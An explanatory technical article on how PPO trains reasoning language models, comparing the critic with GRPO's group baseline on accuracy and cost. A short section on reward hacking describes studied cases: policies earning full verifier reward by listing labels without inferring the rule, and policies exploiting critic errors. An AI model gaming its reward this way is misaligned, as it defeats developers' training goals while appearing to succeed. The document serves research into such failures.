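# The critic in PPO training of reasoning models: its cost, its accuracy, and how its errors can be exploited

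## How PPO trains a reasoning model, and what the critic does

Reinforcement learning improves a system by letting it act, scoring its actions and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is one of the most widely used algorithms for this. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's InstructGPT was the first large-scale use of PPO on language models, in 2022. Developers now use PPO and related algorithms to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before answering.

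PPO trains two models together. The policy is the language model being improved, and the critic, or value model, predicts from an unfinished answer how much reward the finished one will earn. Those predictions help determine how much credit or blame each part of an answer receives. Critics require a lot of computing resources and are often inaccurate on long chains of reasoning. According to Yang and colleagues, methods without a critic have become the default for language models, although some researchers have continued trying to fix the critic instead. A policy might also learn to exploit the critic's errors, much as policies exploit flaws in a reward.

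### One problem, one training step

In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed one answer to a trigonometry problem with an unknown constant *a*. The policy correctly writes "At a=0: sin² x=0" but then wrongly claims that x = 0 is the only solution, although the sine is also zero at π, 2π and so on. When the answer is complete, a verifier (here a program that compares the final result with the known solution) returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

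That single number is the only feedback. Answers in this experiment could be up to 8,192 tokens long, and the training algorithm has to work out what each token contributed. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. It would be sensible to blame the claim after the correct line and not the correct line itself.

NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, a guide to the company's training software, describes the steps in each training cycle. The policy writes a batch of answers, such as 16 to each of 32 problems in the guide's example. The verifier scores them. The critic then predicts the reward at every token of every answer, and the software combines the predictions and scores into a credit for each token. The software updates the critic, then the policy, and starts the cycle again with new answers.

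### Value, advantage and baseline

Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the answer. The prefix at step t is the prompt plus everything written so far:

sₜ = (x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy, and R is its reward, 1 or 0. The true value of a prefix is the average reward that the current policy would earn if it continued from there many times. With a reward of 1 or 0 this is simply the probability of success:

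V(sₜ) = Pr(R = 1 | sₜ)

Many applications of reinforcement learning also discount rewards, so that later ones count for less. Nearly all language model training omits discounting. Yang and colleagues point out that, with a single reward at the end, discounting would reduce the reward for longer answers.

The advantage of a token measures how much better it is than what the policy does on average at that prefix. Let Q(sₜ, yₜ) be the average reward once the policy has written yₜ and then carries on as usual. Then

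A(sₜ, yₜ) = Q(sₜ, yₜ) − V(sₜ)

In a game or on a robot, the world may respond to an action in several ways, and Q has to average over them. Text is simpler. Writing yₜ leads to exactly one new prefix, sₜ₊₁, and earns nothing on the way, so Q(sₜ, yₜ) is just V(sₜ₊₁). The advantage becomes a difference of two values, a step that Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, justify by this same determinism:

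A(sₜ, yₜ) = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

It is the true value after the token minus the true value before it. For the last token, R replaces the value after it.

Wang and colleagues estimated such differences by sampling many continuations from fixed points in an answer. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.992 across the false claim about x = 0, so the policy must have been almost certain to succeed before the claim and almost certain to fail after it. In a different answer, a correct counting step ("Choose 2 of the remaining 4") raised the chance by 0.430. Changes this large are rare. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps hardly change the chance of success on competition problems from the MATH dataset. The advantages along a rollout add up to R − V(s₁), the result minus the result expected from the prompt alone, so estimating them well amounts to dividing that total among the tokens.

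The update to the policy weights each token by its advantage:

update = average over rollouts of Σₜ A(sₜ, yₜ) · ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ)

Here π(yₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gives the token, and ∇ log π is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability. The update makes the token more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The true advantages are unknown during training, so the algorithm has to estimate them. The crudest estimate is R itself, but using it raises the probability of every token in a correct answer, including mistakes. This gives the right update when averaged over enough rollouts, but any one batch is very noisy. The standard way to reduce this noise is to subtract a baseline from R, a number that does not depend on the token being evaluated.

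It may seem odd that one can subtract something from the reward without changing what the policy learns. A case with two tokens shows why. At some prefix the policy writes token G or token H, each with probability 0.5. After G the answer succeeds 90% of the time, after H 30%, so the true value of the prefix is 0.6. A single parameter controls the choice, and ∇ log π is +0.5 for G and −0.5 for H. Without a baseline the expected update is

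0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

and with a baseline of 0.6 it is

0.5 × 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6) − 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.6) = 0.15

The baseline's effects through the two tokens cancel on average, so the average update stays at 0.15, but the variance of a single sampled update drops from about 0.13 to about 0.04. A badly wrong baseline of 0.1 also leaves the average at 0.15, though the variance rises back to 0.10.

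*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the general argument. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1 whatever the parameters, so the average of ∇ log π over those tokens is zero. Subtracting a baseline that is the same for every token therefore leaves the expected update unchanged. If the baseline instead depended on the token, and was 0.9 for G and 0.3 for H, the expected update would be zero even though G is the better choice.

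### Where the critic comes in

The true value V(sₜ) is a good baseline, and the critic estimates it as V̂(sₜ). If PPO uses the critic only as a baseline, the estimated advantage is R − V̂(sₜ). A critic error, meaning the prediction minus the true value, then adds noise but cancels on average, like the wrong baseline of 0.1. PPO usually also uses the critic's predictions at later prefixes in place of reward that has not yet arrived, which is called bootstrapping. A formula called generalised advantage estimation (GAE) sets how much PPO bootstraps. Errors in these later predictions do not cancel in the same way.

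The critic is itself a language model. Developers typically start it from a copy of the policy, or from a reward model if they have one, and replace the layer that chooses the next token with one that outputs a single number. Training then minimises the average squared gap between prediction and result:

critic loss = average over all prefixes of (V̂(sₜ) − R)²

Every prefix in a rollout has the same target. If the trigonometry answer fails, the critic receives a target of 0 for both the false claim and the correct line before it, even though the policy would nearly always have succeeded from the correct line. The critic can still learn the true value of each prefix, because the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the targets, which equals that value. But this takes many rollouts through similar prefixes.

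### The clipped objective

Writing answers takes most of the time in a training run, so PPO uses each batch for several updates (NVIDIA's example makes four passes). After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. Schulman and colleagues found that repeated steps on the same data often changed the policy destructively, and they designed PPO's objective to prevent it. Let ρₜ be the token's probability under the policy now, divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, and let Âₜ be the estimated advantage. PPO maximises

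average of min( ρₜ · Âₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Âₜ )

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. Suppose that ε is 0.2, the paper's suggested value, and that a token had probability 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops growing once the probability reaches 0.12. If its advantage is negative, there is nothing more to gain below 0.08. The minimum keeps the correction alive in the opposite case: when the probability has moved the wrong way, the clip does not apply and the full penalty remains. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, PPO scored 0.82 with this clip and −0.39 with no constraint at all. Settings for language models vary a little, and NVIDIA's example allows a ratio of up to 1.28 on the upper side.

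Clipping limits only the size of a change, so if an error in the critic gives Âₜ the wrong sign, the objective still rewards moving the token's probability by about a fifth in the wrong direction. The next batch then starts from the changed policy.

### Four models, and two that people confuse with the critic

A standard PPO run uses four language models (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026, *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*).

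| Component | What it returns | Does training change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Probabilities for the next token | Yes |
| Critic | Predicted reward at every prefix | Yes |
| Reference model | Token probabilities of a frozen earlier copy of the policy | No |
| Reward model, or a verifier in its place | A score for the finished answer | No |

Developers can use the reference model to penalise drift by subtracting from the reward an amount that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the original ones. The formulas above omit this penalty, and NVIDIA's maths example sets it to zero. Without the penalty, and with a verifier in place of the reward model, the policy and the critic are the only language models that still affect the update.

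A reward model scores finished answers and defines the policy's objective, while a critic predicts the score that the current policy will get from a given prefix. Both are language models that output a number, and a critic may start as a copy of a reward model. Besta and colleagues explain that the reward model stays frozen so that the objective does not change. The critic has to keep learning because the policy may later usually succeed from a prefix where it now usually fails.

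A process reward model is even easier to mistake for a critic, because it also produces scores partway through an answer. It scores individual reasoning steps, and training uses those scores as reward. A process reward model trained on human labels estimates whether a step is correct, while a critic estimates whether the policy will end up right. If a step contains an arithmetic slip that the policy nearly always catches two lines later, the step should get a low score, but the value of the prefix is high. A sound opening to a problem that the policy cannot finish has a high score but a value near zero.

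The line between a process reward model and a critic is blurred in practice. Yang and colleagues describe process reward models whose labels come from sampling continuations of each step and counting the successes, which is also how one would estimate the step's true value. Such a model is close to a critic for some older, fixed policy. The two still differ in how their outputs are used. A process reward model's scores are part of the policy's objective, so the policy is rewarded for producing a step with an undeserved high score, even if the step doesn't help it reach a correct answer. A critic's predictions only affect how a reward from another source is shared out across the response.

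### The group baseline

One can also get a baseline without training a second model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with each other. For n rollouts with rewards r₁, …, rₙ, every token of rollout i receives the advantage

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each token of a correct answer gets about +1.73 and each token of a wrong one about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches nothing. The mean does include the answer's own reward, which seems to break the rule about baselines, but the effect is only to shrink the difference between that answer and the others by a factor of (n − 1)/n.

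GRPO keeps the clipped objective and saves the memory and computing time that the critic uses, but it no longer distinguishes between tokens. It uses the group mean to estimate the value of the prompt and applies that estimate at every later prefix, so in a failed trigonometry answer the correct line is penalized as much as the false claim.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without accomplishing the intended task. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) give an example in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. The task is to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the verifier checks only whether the response labels those examples correctly. Models trained against it often list the labels one by one instead of inferring the rule, and still receive a reward of 1.

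Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for both single answers and whole training runs. Moya and colleagues count an answer as a hack if it is wrong but the verifier accepts it. In a training run, they look for reward that rises while correctness falls. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines reward hacking in nearly the same way, as a policy raising its trained reward while the true objective falls. In both uses, the error is in the reward. When a critic overrates a prefix, the reward doesn't change. A wrong answer that scored 0 still scores 0, and the critic's error can affect the policy only through the advantages.

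## How generalised advantage estimation depends on the critic

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) blends the result of the whole answer with the critic's predictions at later prefixes. A parameter λ (lambda), from 0 to 1, sets the proportions. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) developed the method on simulated robots two years before PPO. Its formula also discounts later rewards, but the version below does not.

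### From one residual to a weighted average

GAE starts from the one-step residual, which is the reward for a token plus the critic's next prediction minus its current one:

δₜ = rₜ + V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

The reward rₜ is zero for every token except the last. After the last token there is nothing left to predict, so the final residual is R minus the critic's last prediction.

With an exact critic, δₜ would equal the true advantage V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), and PPO would need nothing else. Real critics make errors, and a single residual contains them in full. Looking further ahead reduces the dependence on any one prediction. When k successive residuals are added together, the predictions in between cancel:

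δₜ + δₜ₊₁ + … + δₜ₊ₖ₋₁ = V̂(sₜ₊ₖ) − V̂(sₜ)

This k-step estimate compares the current prediction with the one k tokens later, or with R if the answer ends first. GAE averages the estimates for all values of k. The one-step estimate has weight 1 − λ, the two-step estimate (1 − λ)λ, the three-step estimate (1 − λ)λ², and so on. The residual l tokens ahead appears in every estimate that reaches past it, and its weights add up to λˡ, so the whole average simplifies to

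Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The sum stops at the end of the answer, and the estimate that uses the real result takes all the remaining weight. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, write GAE in this finite form. If n more tokens follow the current one and the only reward comes at the end, it becomes

Âₜ = (1 − λ)[V̂(sₜ₊₁) + λV̂(sₜ₊₂) + … + λⁿ⁻¹V̂(sₜ₊ₙ)] + λⁿR − V̂(sₜ)

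The weights on the later predictions and on the real result, R, add up to 1, so GAE subtracts the current prediction from a weighted average of the later predictions and R. The weight on R is λⁿ.

The choice of λ can change whether PPO makes a token more or less likely. Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.7 before the second and 0.6 before the third, and the answer then fails and gets a reward of 0. The residuals are +0.2, −0.1 and −0.6. At λ = 0 the first token has an advantage of +0.2, so PPO makes it more likely. At λ = 0.5 its advantage is zero, so PPO doesn't push its probability in either direction. At λ = 1 its advantage is −0.5, so PPO makes it less likely. The later residuals correct for the critic's high early predictions, and λ controls how much of that correction reaches the first token.

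### The two ends

At λ = 0 only the first residual remains:

Âₜ = V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

When λ = 0, every token but the last gets its credit from the difference between two critic predictions, and the real result has no direct effect on it. Schulman and colleagues found that this setting caused too much bias and performed poorly on their robots. Language model critics are not obviously better suited to it. Wang and colleagues took the changes a standard critic predicted between fixed points in an answer and compared them with their own sampled estimates. The signs matched 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, which is about the rate expected by chance. The critic predicted a rise of 0.036 across the false claim about x = 0, although that claim left almost no chance of success.

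At λ = 1 all the residuals count equally and the sum telescopes, leaving

Âₜ = R − V̂(sₜ)

When λ = 1, every later prediction cancels and the critic is only a baseline, so its errors do not bias the update. *SPPO* (2026) describes λ = 1 as standard for reasoning tasks with a single final reward, although many PPO implementations still default to 0.95.

### How quickly the final reward fades

When λ is between 0 and 1, the weight λⁿ on the final reward shrinks exponentially with n, the number of steps from the end of the answer. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, point out that with λ = 0.95, only about 0.6% of the final reward reaches a token 100 steps back. At 1,000 steps, the fraction is about 5 × 10⁻²³.

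| λ | Effective horizon 1/(1 − λ) | Share of the reward 100 tokens back | 1,000 tokens back | 8,000 tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 tokens | 0.6% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 tokens | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 tokens | 90% | 37% | 0.03% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 tokens | 99% | 90% | 45% |
| 1 | unlimited | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The effective horizon is the sum of the weights 1 + λ + λ² + …, or 1/(1 − λ). Schulman and colleagues explain that residuals much further ahead than this have almost no effect on the GAE estimate. At λ = 0.95 the horizon is 20 tokens, roughly one sentence. For a token near the start of a long answer, 99.4% of the blend comes from the critic's predictions at the next 100 prefixes.

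If a useless critic predicts 0.6 everywhere, all the residuals are zero except the last, which is +0.4 for a correct answer and −0.6 for a wrong one. With λ = 0.95, a token 20 steps from the end has an advantage of about +0.14 or −0.21. A token 1,000 steps from the end has an advantage of practically zero either way, so the result has practically no effect on PPO's update for that token. If the critic instead has a systematic error, such as predictions that rise steadily along every answer, early tokens get the same credit in correct and wrong answers.

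*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traces the popularity of 0.95 to older applications of reinforcement learning, namely Atari games and the robot simulator MuJoCo. Rewards there arrive throughout a run and add up, which makes the totals noisy, so cutting off distant rewards is worth some bias. In the 2015 experiments, the best values were 0.92 to 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart and 0.96 to 0.99 for a walking two-legged robot. The robot received a reward every hundredth of a second, mainly for moving forward. With the discount included, its effective horizon was roughly 20 to 70 timesteps, which is less than a second but long enough to collect dozens of real rewards. In a mathematical argument, by contrast, a 20-token stretch contains no reward unless the answer ends there, and a bad assumption may cause an error thousands of tokens later.

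A fixed λ also treats short and long answers very differently. The result still has a fair amount of influence on the first token of a 30-token answer but none on the first token of a 3,000-token one. Yue and colleagues therefore made the horizon proportional to the length L of the answer:

1/(1 − λ) = αL

They set α to 0.05, so the horizon is always 5% of the answer's length. This gives a λ of 0.99 for a 2,000-token answer and 0.998 for a 10,000-token one. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, the system scored 60 with the length adjustment and 45 without it.

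The adjustment makes the critic's influence consistent across lengths, but not necessarily small. Wei and colleagues show that about e^(−1/α) of the reward reaches the first token of a long answer, whatever its length. For α = 0.05 that share is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so even with the adjustment, the advantage estimates at the start of an answer effectively depend on the critic alone. Raising α to 0.5 or 1.5 increases the share to 14% or 51%.

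### Bias against noise

Setting λ = 1 removes the bias, but a smaller λ can still be preferable because R − V̂(sₜ) is noisy. It includes the effects of every later token as well as the current one. If the policy solves a problem half the time, even an exact critic would give the first tokens of an answer advantages of about +0.5 or −0.5, depending on the result, however little those tokens affected it.

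Lowering λ removes much of this noise. With an exact critic, the later residuals average zero whatever the current token was, so they add only noise to that token's estimate. If the residuals all had equal variance, the variance of an estimate 1,000 tokens from the end would be about 100 times larger at λ = 1 than at λ = 0.95. With an exact critic, lowering λ would also add no bias, because λ below 1 introduces bias only when the critic's predictions are wrong.

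Bias, when it occurs, is a more serious problem than noise. Schulman and colleagues warn that a biased method can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data, while more samples always reduce noise. Wei and colleagues tested what this means for the choice of λ by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, on mathematics problems. They compared PPO with GRPO, which has no critic bias, using batches of 4 to 4,096 answers. At batches of 4 and 16, the best PPO setting beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points. From 1,024 answers upwards, GRPO beat the PPO setting that relied most on the critic (α = 0.1), but PPO with α of 0.5 or 1.5 matched it.

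Their measurements on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, support the same explanation. They estimated the true direction of improvement from about two million runs. At every checkpoint they measured from update 500 onwards, PPO's average update pointed further from that direction than GRPO's. The gap was widest in the setting with the most bootstrapping, where it also grew during training. PPO's updates were less noisy in 66 of 90 comparisons, but a large batch makes that advantage less valuable and doesn't correct the error in direction.

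Even a small reduction in λ can make training unstable if the critic is bad. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should have reached nearly full reward. They used a variant of PPO that limits the change in a token's probability instead of the ratio between its new and old probabilities. Training was stable at λ = 1 but unstable at 0.99. Their critic could at first predict values outside the possible range of 0 to 1, and once they restricted it to that range, training at 0.99 became stable.

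### λ in the critic's own training

So far λ has determined the policy's advantages. Many PPO implementations also use it to build the critic's training targets, by adding the current prediction back to the estimated advantage:

target for V̂(sₜ) = Âₜ + V̂(sₜ)
= (1 − λ)[V̂(sₜ₊₁) + λV̂(sₜ₊₂) + … + λⁿ⁻¹V̂(sₜ₊ₙ)] + λⁿR

At λ = 1 the critic's target is R, as in the critic loss given earlier. At lower values of λ, the critic learns partly from its own predictions from before the update, and far from the end of an answer it learns almost entirely from them. At λ = 0.95, a critic that predicted 0.7 at every prefix would already match nearly all of its targets, however often the policy failed.

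The result can still reach early prefixes indirectly. The critic first learns which endings fail, then lowers its predictions for prefixes shortly before those endings, and continues backwards in later rounds. If the policy wrote the same 8,000-token answer in every round and the critic matched its targets exactly each time, the result would move back about 20 tokens per round at λ = 0.95 and take about 400 rounds to reach the beginning. A neural network can speed this up by generalising between similar prefixes, but the values it has to learn keep changing as the policy changes.

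Schulman and colleagues tried both kinds of target on their robots and noticed no difference in performance. This makes sense because their robots earned rewards at every step, so the critic never had to carry information back from a single distant result.

The difference is large in language models. When Yue and colleagues stopped using a separate λ of 1 for the critic, their AIME score fell from 60 to 33, a bigger drop than removing the length adjustment caused. Qi and colleagues found that training became faster and more stable when they raised the critic's λ from 0.99 to 1 and kept the policy's at 0.99.

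Their experiment also exposed a flaw in explained variance, a common measure for monitoring critics. It is the share of the variation in the targets that the critic predicts, and a perfect score is 1. When the targets were calculated with λ at 0.99, explained variance quickly approached 1 while the policy's training remained unstable. The critic was predicting targets made largely of its own earlier predictions, so the high score was not evidence that it could predict the real results. Calculating explained variance against the final reward avoids this problem.

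Yuan and colleagues recommend a λ of 1 for the critic and a lower one for the policy, reasoning that fitting predictions to targets tolerates noise better than updating a policy does. Errors in the critic can still bias the policy update when λ is below 1, so their claim that the policy can use any critic in GAE without adding bias is too strong. Their derivation removes the current prediction V̂(sₜ), which is a baseline, but leaves the predictions at later prefixes in the formula. Training the critic on real results may make the errors in those predictions smaller, but it does not stop them from reaching the policy.

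The advantages also need to be calculated before the critic trains on the current batch, as Schulman and colleagues did. If the critic first fitted the batch so closely that every residual was zero, the estimated advantages would also be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

### λ = 1 against values just below it

A supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on a reasoning model trained with GRPO, compares PPO and GRPO on MATH. Both were used to train DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which has 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active for any one token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95 but came close to it with λ at 1. DeepSeek concluded that PPO could compete if carefully tuned, but that GRPO was more practical because it needs neither that tuning nor a second large model as the critic.

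The result is good evidence against 0.95 as a default for this kind of task, but weaker evidence about critics in general. At λ = 1 the critic is only a baseline, so DeepSeek's better PPO run did not use the critic's values for later tokens when computing each advantage. The supplement gives a single λ for each run. If that value applied to the critic's targets too, the run at 0.95 may have done worse because of a badly trained critic as well as biased advantages. Yuan and colleagues kept the critic's λ at 1 and got better results with a policy λ of 0.95 than with 1.

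DeepSeek tested no values of λ between 0.95 and 1, a range that contains most of the interesting settings for long answers. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) tried a λ of 0.999888 on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated reasoning puzzles. They chose this value so that about 40% of the final reward would reach the first token of an 8,192-token answer. The 8,192-token limit in their experiment included the prompt, and answers could have at most 6,144 tokens, so at least 50% actually reached the first token. The policy earned clearly more reward than with λ = 1, both with an ordinary critic and with one that could also see the correct answer.

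A change of about 0.0001 in λ matters because λ is multiplied by itself thousands of times. For the first token of an 8,192-token answer to get between 10% and 90% of the reward, λ has to lie between about 0.99972 and 0.99999. A search over 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 1 misses this range, because early tokens get almost none of the reward at the first three values and all of it at 1. Venkatraman and colleagues note that several earlier studies, including DeepSeek's, compared 1 only with values far too low for the length of their answers. Searching over horizons instead, such as 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 tokens, would cover the range much better.

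The evidence for values of λ just below 1 is thin. The *Le Critique* result comes from two runs per setting of a 4-billion-parameter model on one set of puzzles, and it measures reward during training. The paper's main experiments all used λ = 1. Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern on their 1,460 problems. With λ fixed at 0.99, the model fitted the training problems fastest, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 peaked early and then declined. Setting λ to 1 avoided the decline but slowed learning. The best compromise was a length-adjusted λ with α = 0.4, which lets about 8% of the reward reach the first token. In the simulated control tasks of Wei and colleagues, however, light bootstrapping made almost no difference. PPO with λ = 1 scored within 0.004 of PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1, although the longest task lasted only 200 steps.

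## What a critic costs, and what it costs to replace one

A critic as large as the policy roughly doubles both the arithmetic in training and the memory needed for parameters and optimiser state. It also learns slowly, because each long answer gives it only one result to learn from. GRPO replaces the critic by sampling several answers to each prompt and using their mean reward as the baseline, but generating the extra answers also takes compute.

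### Memory

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) calculated that training takes 16 bytes per parameter in a common setup that combines mixed precision (a mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers) with Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every parameter. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this figure.

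| What training stores | Bytes per parameter | For a 32-billion-parameter critic |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, 16-bit | 2 | 64 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 64 GB |
| Parameters, 32-bit copy | 4 | 128 GB |
| Adam's two running averages, 32-bit | 8 | 256 GB |
| Total | 16 | 512 GB |

A policy of the same size also needs 512 GB, so adding the critic doubles the total to 1,024 GB. A frozen model, such as the reference model, has no gradients or optimiser data and needs only 64 GB for its weights. Besta and colleagues add that developers can compress frozen models or move them off the training GPUs.

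These totals are for the whole cluster. Rajbhandari and colleagues' system splits this data among the GPUs instead of giving each one a full copy, so on 64 GPUs the critic would take up 8 GB on each. The table also leaves out activations, the intermediate results a model stores to compute gradients. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model reading 32 sequences of about 1,000 tokens, activations took about 60 GB, or 8 GB if the software recomputed most of them when needed. Reasoning answers are often several times longer than these sequences.

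*Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that Adam's running averages did not improve reinforcement learning on language models. Plain gradient descent doesn't store these averages, which reduces memory from 16 bytes per parameter to 8. A 32-billion-parameter critic would then need 256 GB, provided that it also learns well without Adam. Developers can also use less GPU memory if they accept slower training. NVIDIA's software runs the policy, the critic and text generation on the same GPUs, and keeps the critic in CPU memory except when the critic is predicting or training.

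### Computation and hardware

Besta and colleagues estimate that a backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. The critic needs one forward pass over each answer to predict values, then a forward and a backward pass to learn from it, which adds up to the equivalent of about four forward passes. The policy needs about the same amount, roughly one forward pass to write the answer and the equivalent of three to learn from it. With a verifier and no reference model, a full-size critic therefore raises the arithmetic per answer from about four forward passes to eight.

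Training time usually rises by less than that. The policy needs 8,000 consecutive steps to write an 8,000-token answer, while the critic can process all the tokens of the finished answer in parallel. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) identifies writing answers as a major part of GRPO's training cost across model scales, and adding a critic doesn't slow that part down.

A critic can still require a lot of extra hardware. Venkatraman and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter policies on machines with eight H200 GPUs each. With a group baseline, they used two machines for reasoning puzzles, three for predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and four for Sudoku. Using a critic required two more machines in every case. An ordinary critic did better than the group baseline on the puzzles, slightly worse on the programs and clearly worse on Sudoku. Both methods learned from the same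 number of answers but did not use the same amount of computing.

One of the additional machines trained the critic, and the other ran a separate copy of it to make predictions. The jobs are split because training is asynchronous, so the policy keeps generating answers while other machines compute updates. If one copy of the critic did both jobs, finished answers would have to wait while it trained, and the policy might have changed by the time they were used. The software also has to keep sending new critic parameters to the copy that makes predictions.

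A new critic is no use at first because its output layer starts with random values, so developers often train it alone before they start training the policy. NVIDIA's guide gives an example with 10 such steps, in which the policy writes answers and the verifier scores them as usual, but the policy isn't updated. Venkatraman and colleagues used 20 steps. The scripts for *SPPO* set 50 for the standard PPO baseline, a quarter of its 200-step run with a 7-billion-parameter policy. Several groups found that much longer pretraining helped, including the group that developed SAO, a 2026 method. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest reusing a pretrained critic in many training runs to spread the compute used for pretraining.

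The critic also adds settings to tune. NVIDIA's guide lists the critic's learning rate, the weight of its loss, a limit on how far its predictions may move in one update, and the length of the warm-up, as well as the values of λ. The critic may need different settings from the policy. For example, the *SPPO* scripts gave critics a learning rate five to ten times higher than the policy's.

### One result for thousands of predictions

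Because all the prefixes of an answer share one label, the critic has few independent labels to learn from. If the 512 answers in NVIDIA's example batch were each 8,000 tokens long, the batch would contain about four million training examples but only 512 independent labels. Answers to the same prompt also diverge early, so almost every prefix longer than a few words occurs only once.

Each label is also very noisy because it is always 0 or 1. One could estimate a prefix's value directly by sampling n continuations and averaging their outcomes. If the policy succeeds half the time from that prefix, the standard error is 0.5/√n, so reducing it to 0.05 takes 100 continuations, or up to 800,000 tokens. VinePPO replaces the critic with this kind of sampling, but uses far fewer continuations per prefix.

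A critic avoids this computation if it can generalise from similar prefixes in other answers. Its training requires few extra answers, since outside the warm-up it learns from those already generated to train the policy. But the number of these answers is limited, and old ones become misleading as the policy changes. Venkatraman and colleagues train their critic on each answer up to twice, because old data generally harms critics less than policies.

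### What a group baseline costs

The policy learns from every answer in a group, but the main drawback of a group baseline is that each update covers fewer prompts. If each update uses 128 answers, groups of eight cover 16 prompts, while sampling one answer per prompt covers 128.

Larger groups give a more accurate baseline. Suppose the policy solves a prompt with probability p, and the baseline for each answer is the mean reward of the other K − 1 answers in its group. Its standard error is then

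√( p(1 − p) / (K − 1) )

The error is largest at p = 0.5, the case in this table. The third column compares the variance of the advantages with their variance if the success rate were known exactly.

| Answers per prompt | Standard error of the baseline | Added variance in the advantages | Prompts covered by 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.29 | 33% | 32 |
| 8 | 0.19 | 14% | 16 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 7% | 8 |
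| 32 | 0.09 | 3% | 4 |

An error of 0.19 adds only 14% to the variance. Most of the noise comes from the result of the answer itself, so Venkatraman and colleagues doubt that much larger groups would give the group baseline an advantage over a critic. A larger group also can't make the baseline change as the answer progresses.

Sampling answers in groups also wastes computation on prompts that are too hard or too easy. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of a question that the policy first solves on its tenth attempt. A group of eight answers to that question are all wrong and produce no update, while an easier question, solved on the second attempt, gets more answers than it needs. About 43% of groups of eight contain no correct answer when the success rate is 10%, and about 92% when it is 1%.

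Developers can avoid part of this waste without a critic. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) introduces AERO, which adapts its use of answers to each prompt instead of treating every group alike. On three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, AERO cut training compute by about 48% and time per step by about 45%, and the models scored at least as well as with ordinary GRPO.

Sampling answers in groups also adds waiting time, because no answer's advantage can be computed until the whole group is finished, and one very long answer delays the rest. If 1% of answers are unusually long, about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one, and about 28% of groups of 32 do. *Faster Synchronous On-Policy RL via Straggler-Aware Group Sizing* (Khan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reduced these delays by adjusting the group size during training. Doing without groups helps most when training is asynchronous,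 because in synchronous training the whole batch has to wait for its slowest answer even with one answer per prompt.

Some tasks don't allow a group of attempts. A conversation with a real user, for example, happens only once, so it can't be compared with other attempts.

### AsyPPO: two small critics

The critic doesn't have to be as large as the policy. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) found that a critic with 0.6 billion parameters could improve an 8-billion-parameter policy, though less than a full-size critic did. Adding a second small critic and averaging the predictions barely helped at first. The two critics had started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, so they made nearly identical predictions.

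The AsyPPO method trains two critics on different answers. It splits the answers to each prompt between them, so both critics see every prompt but no answer goes to both. An earlier idea, splitting the data at random, risked giving the critics different prompts and making their predictions diverge for the wrong reasons.

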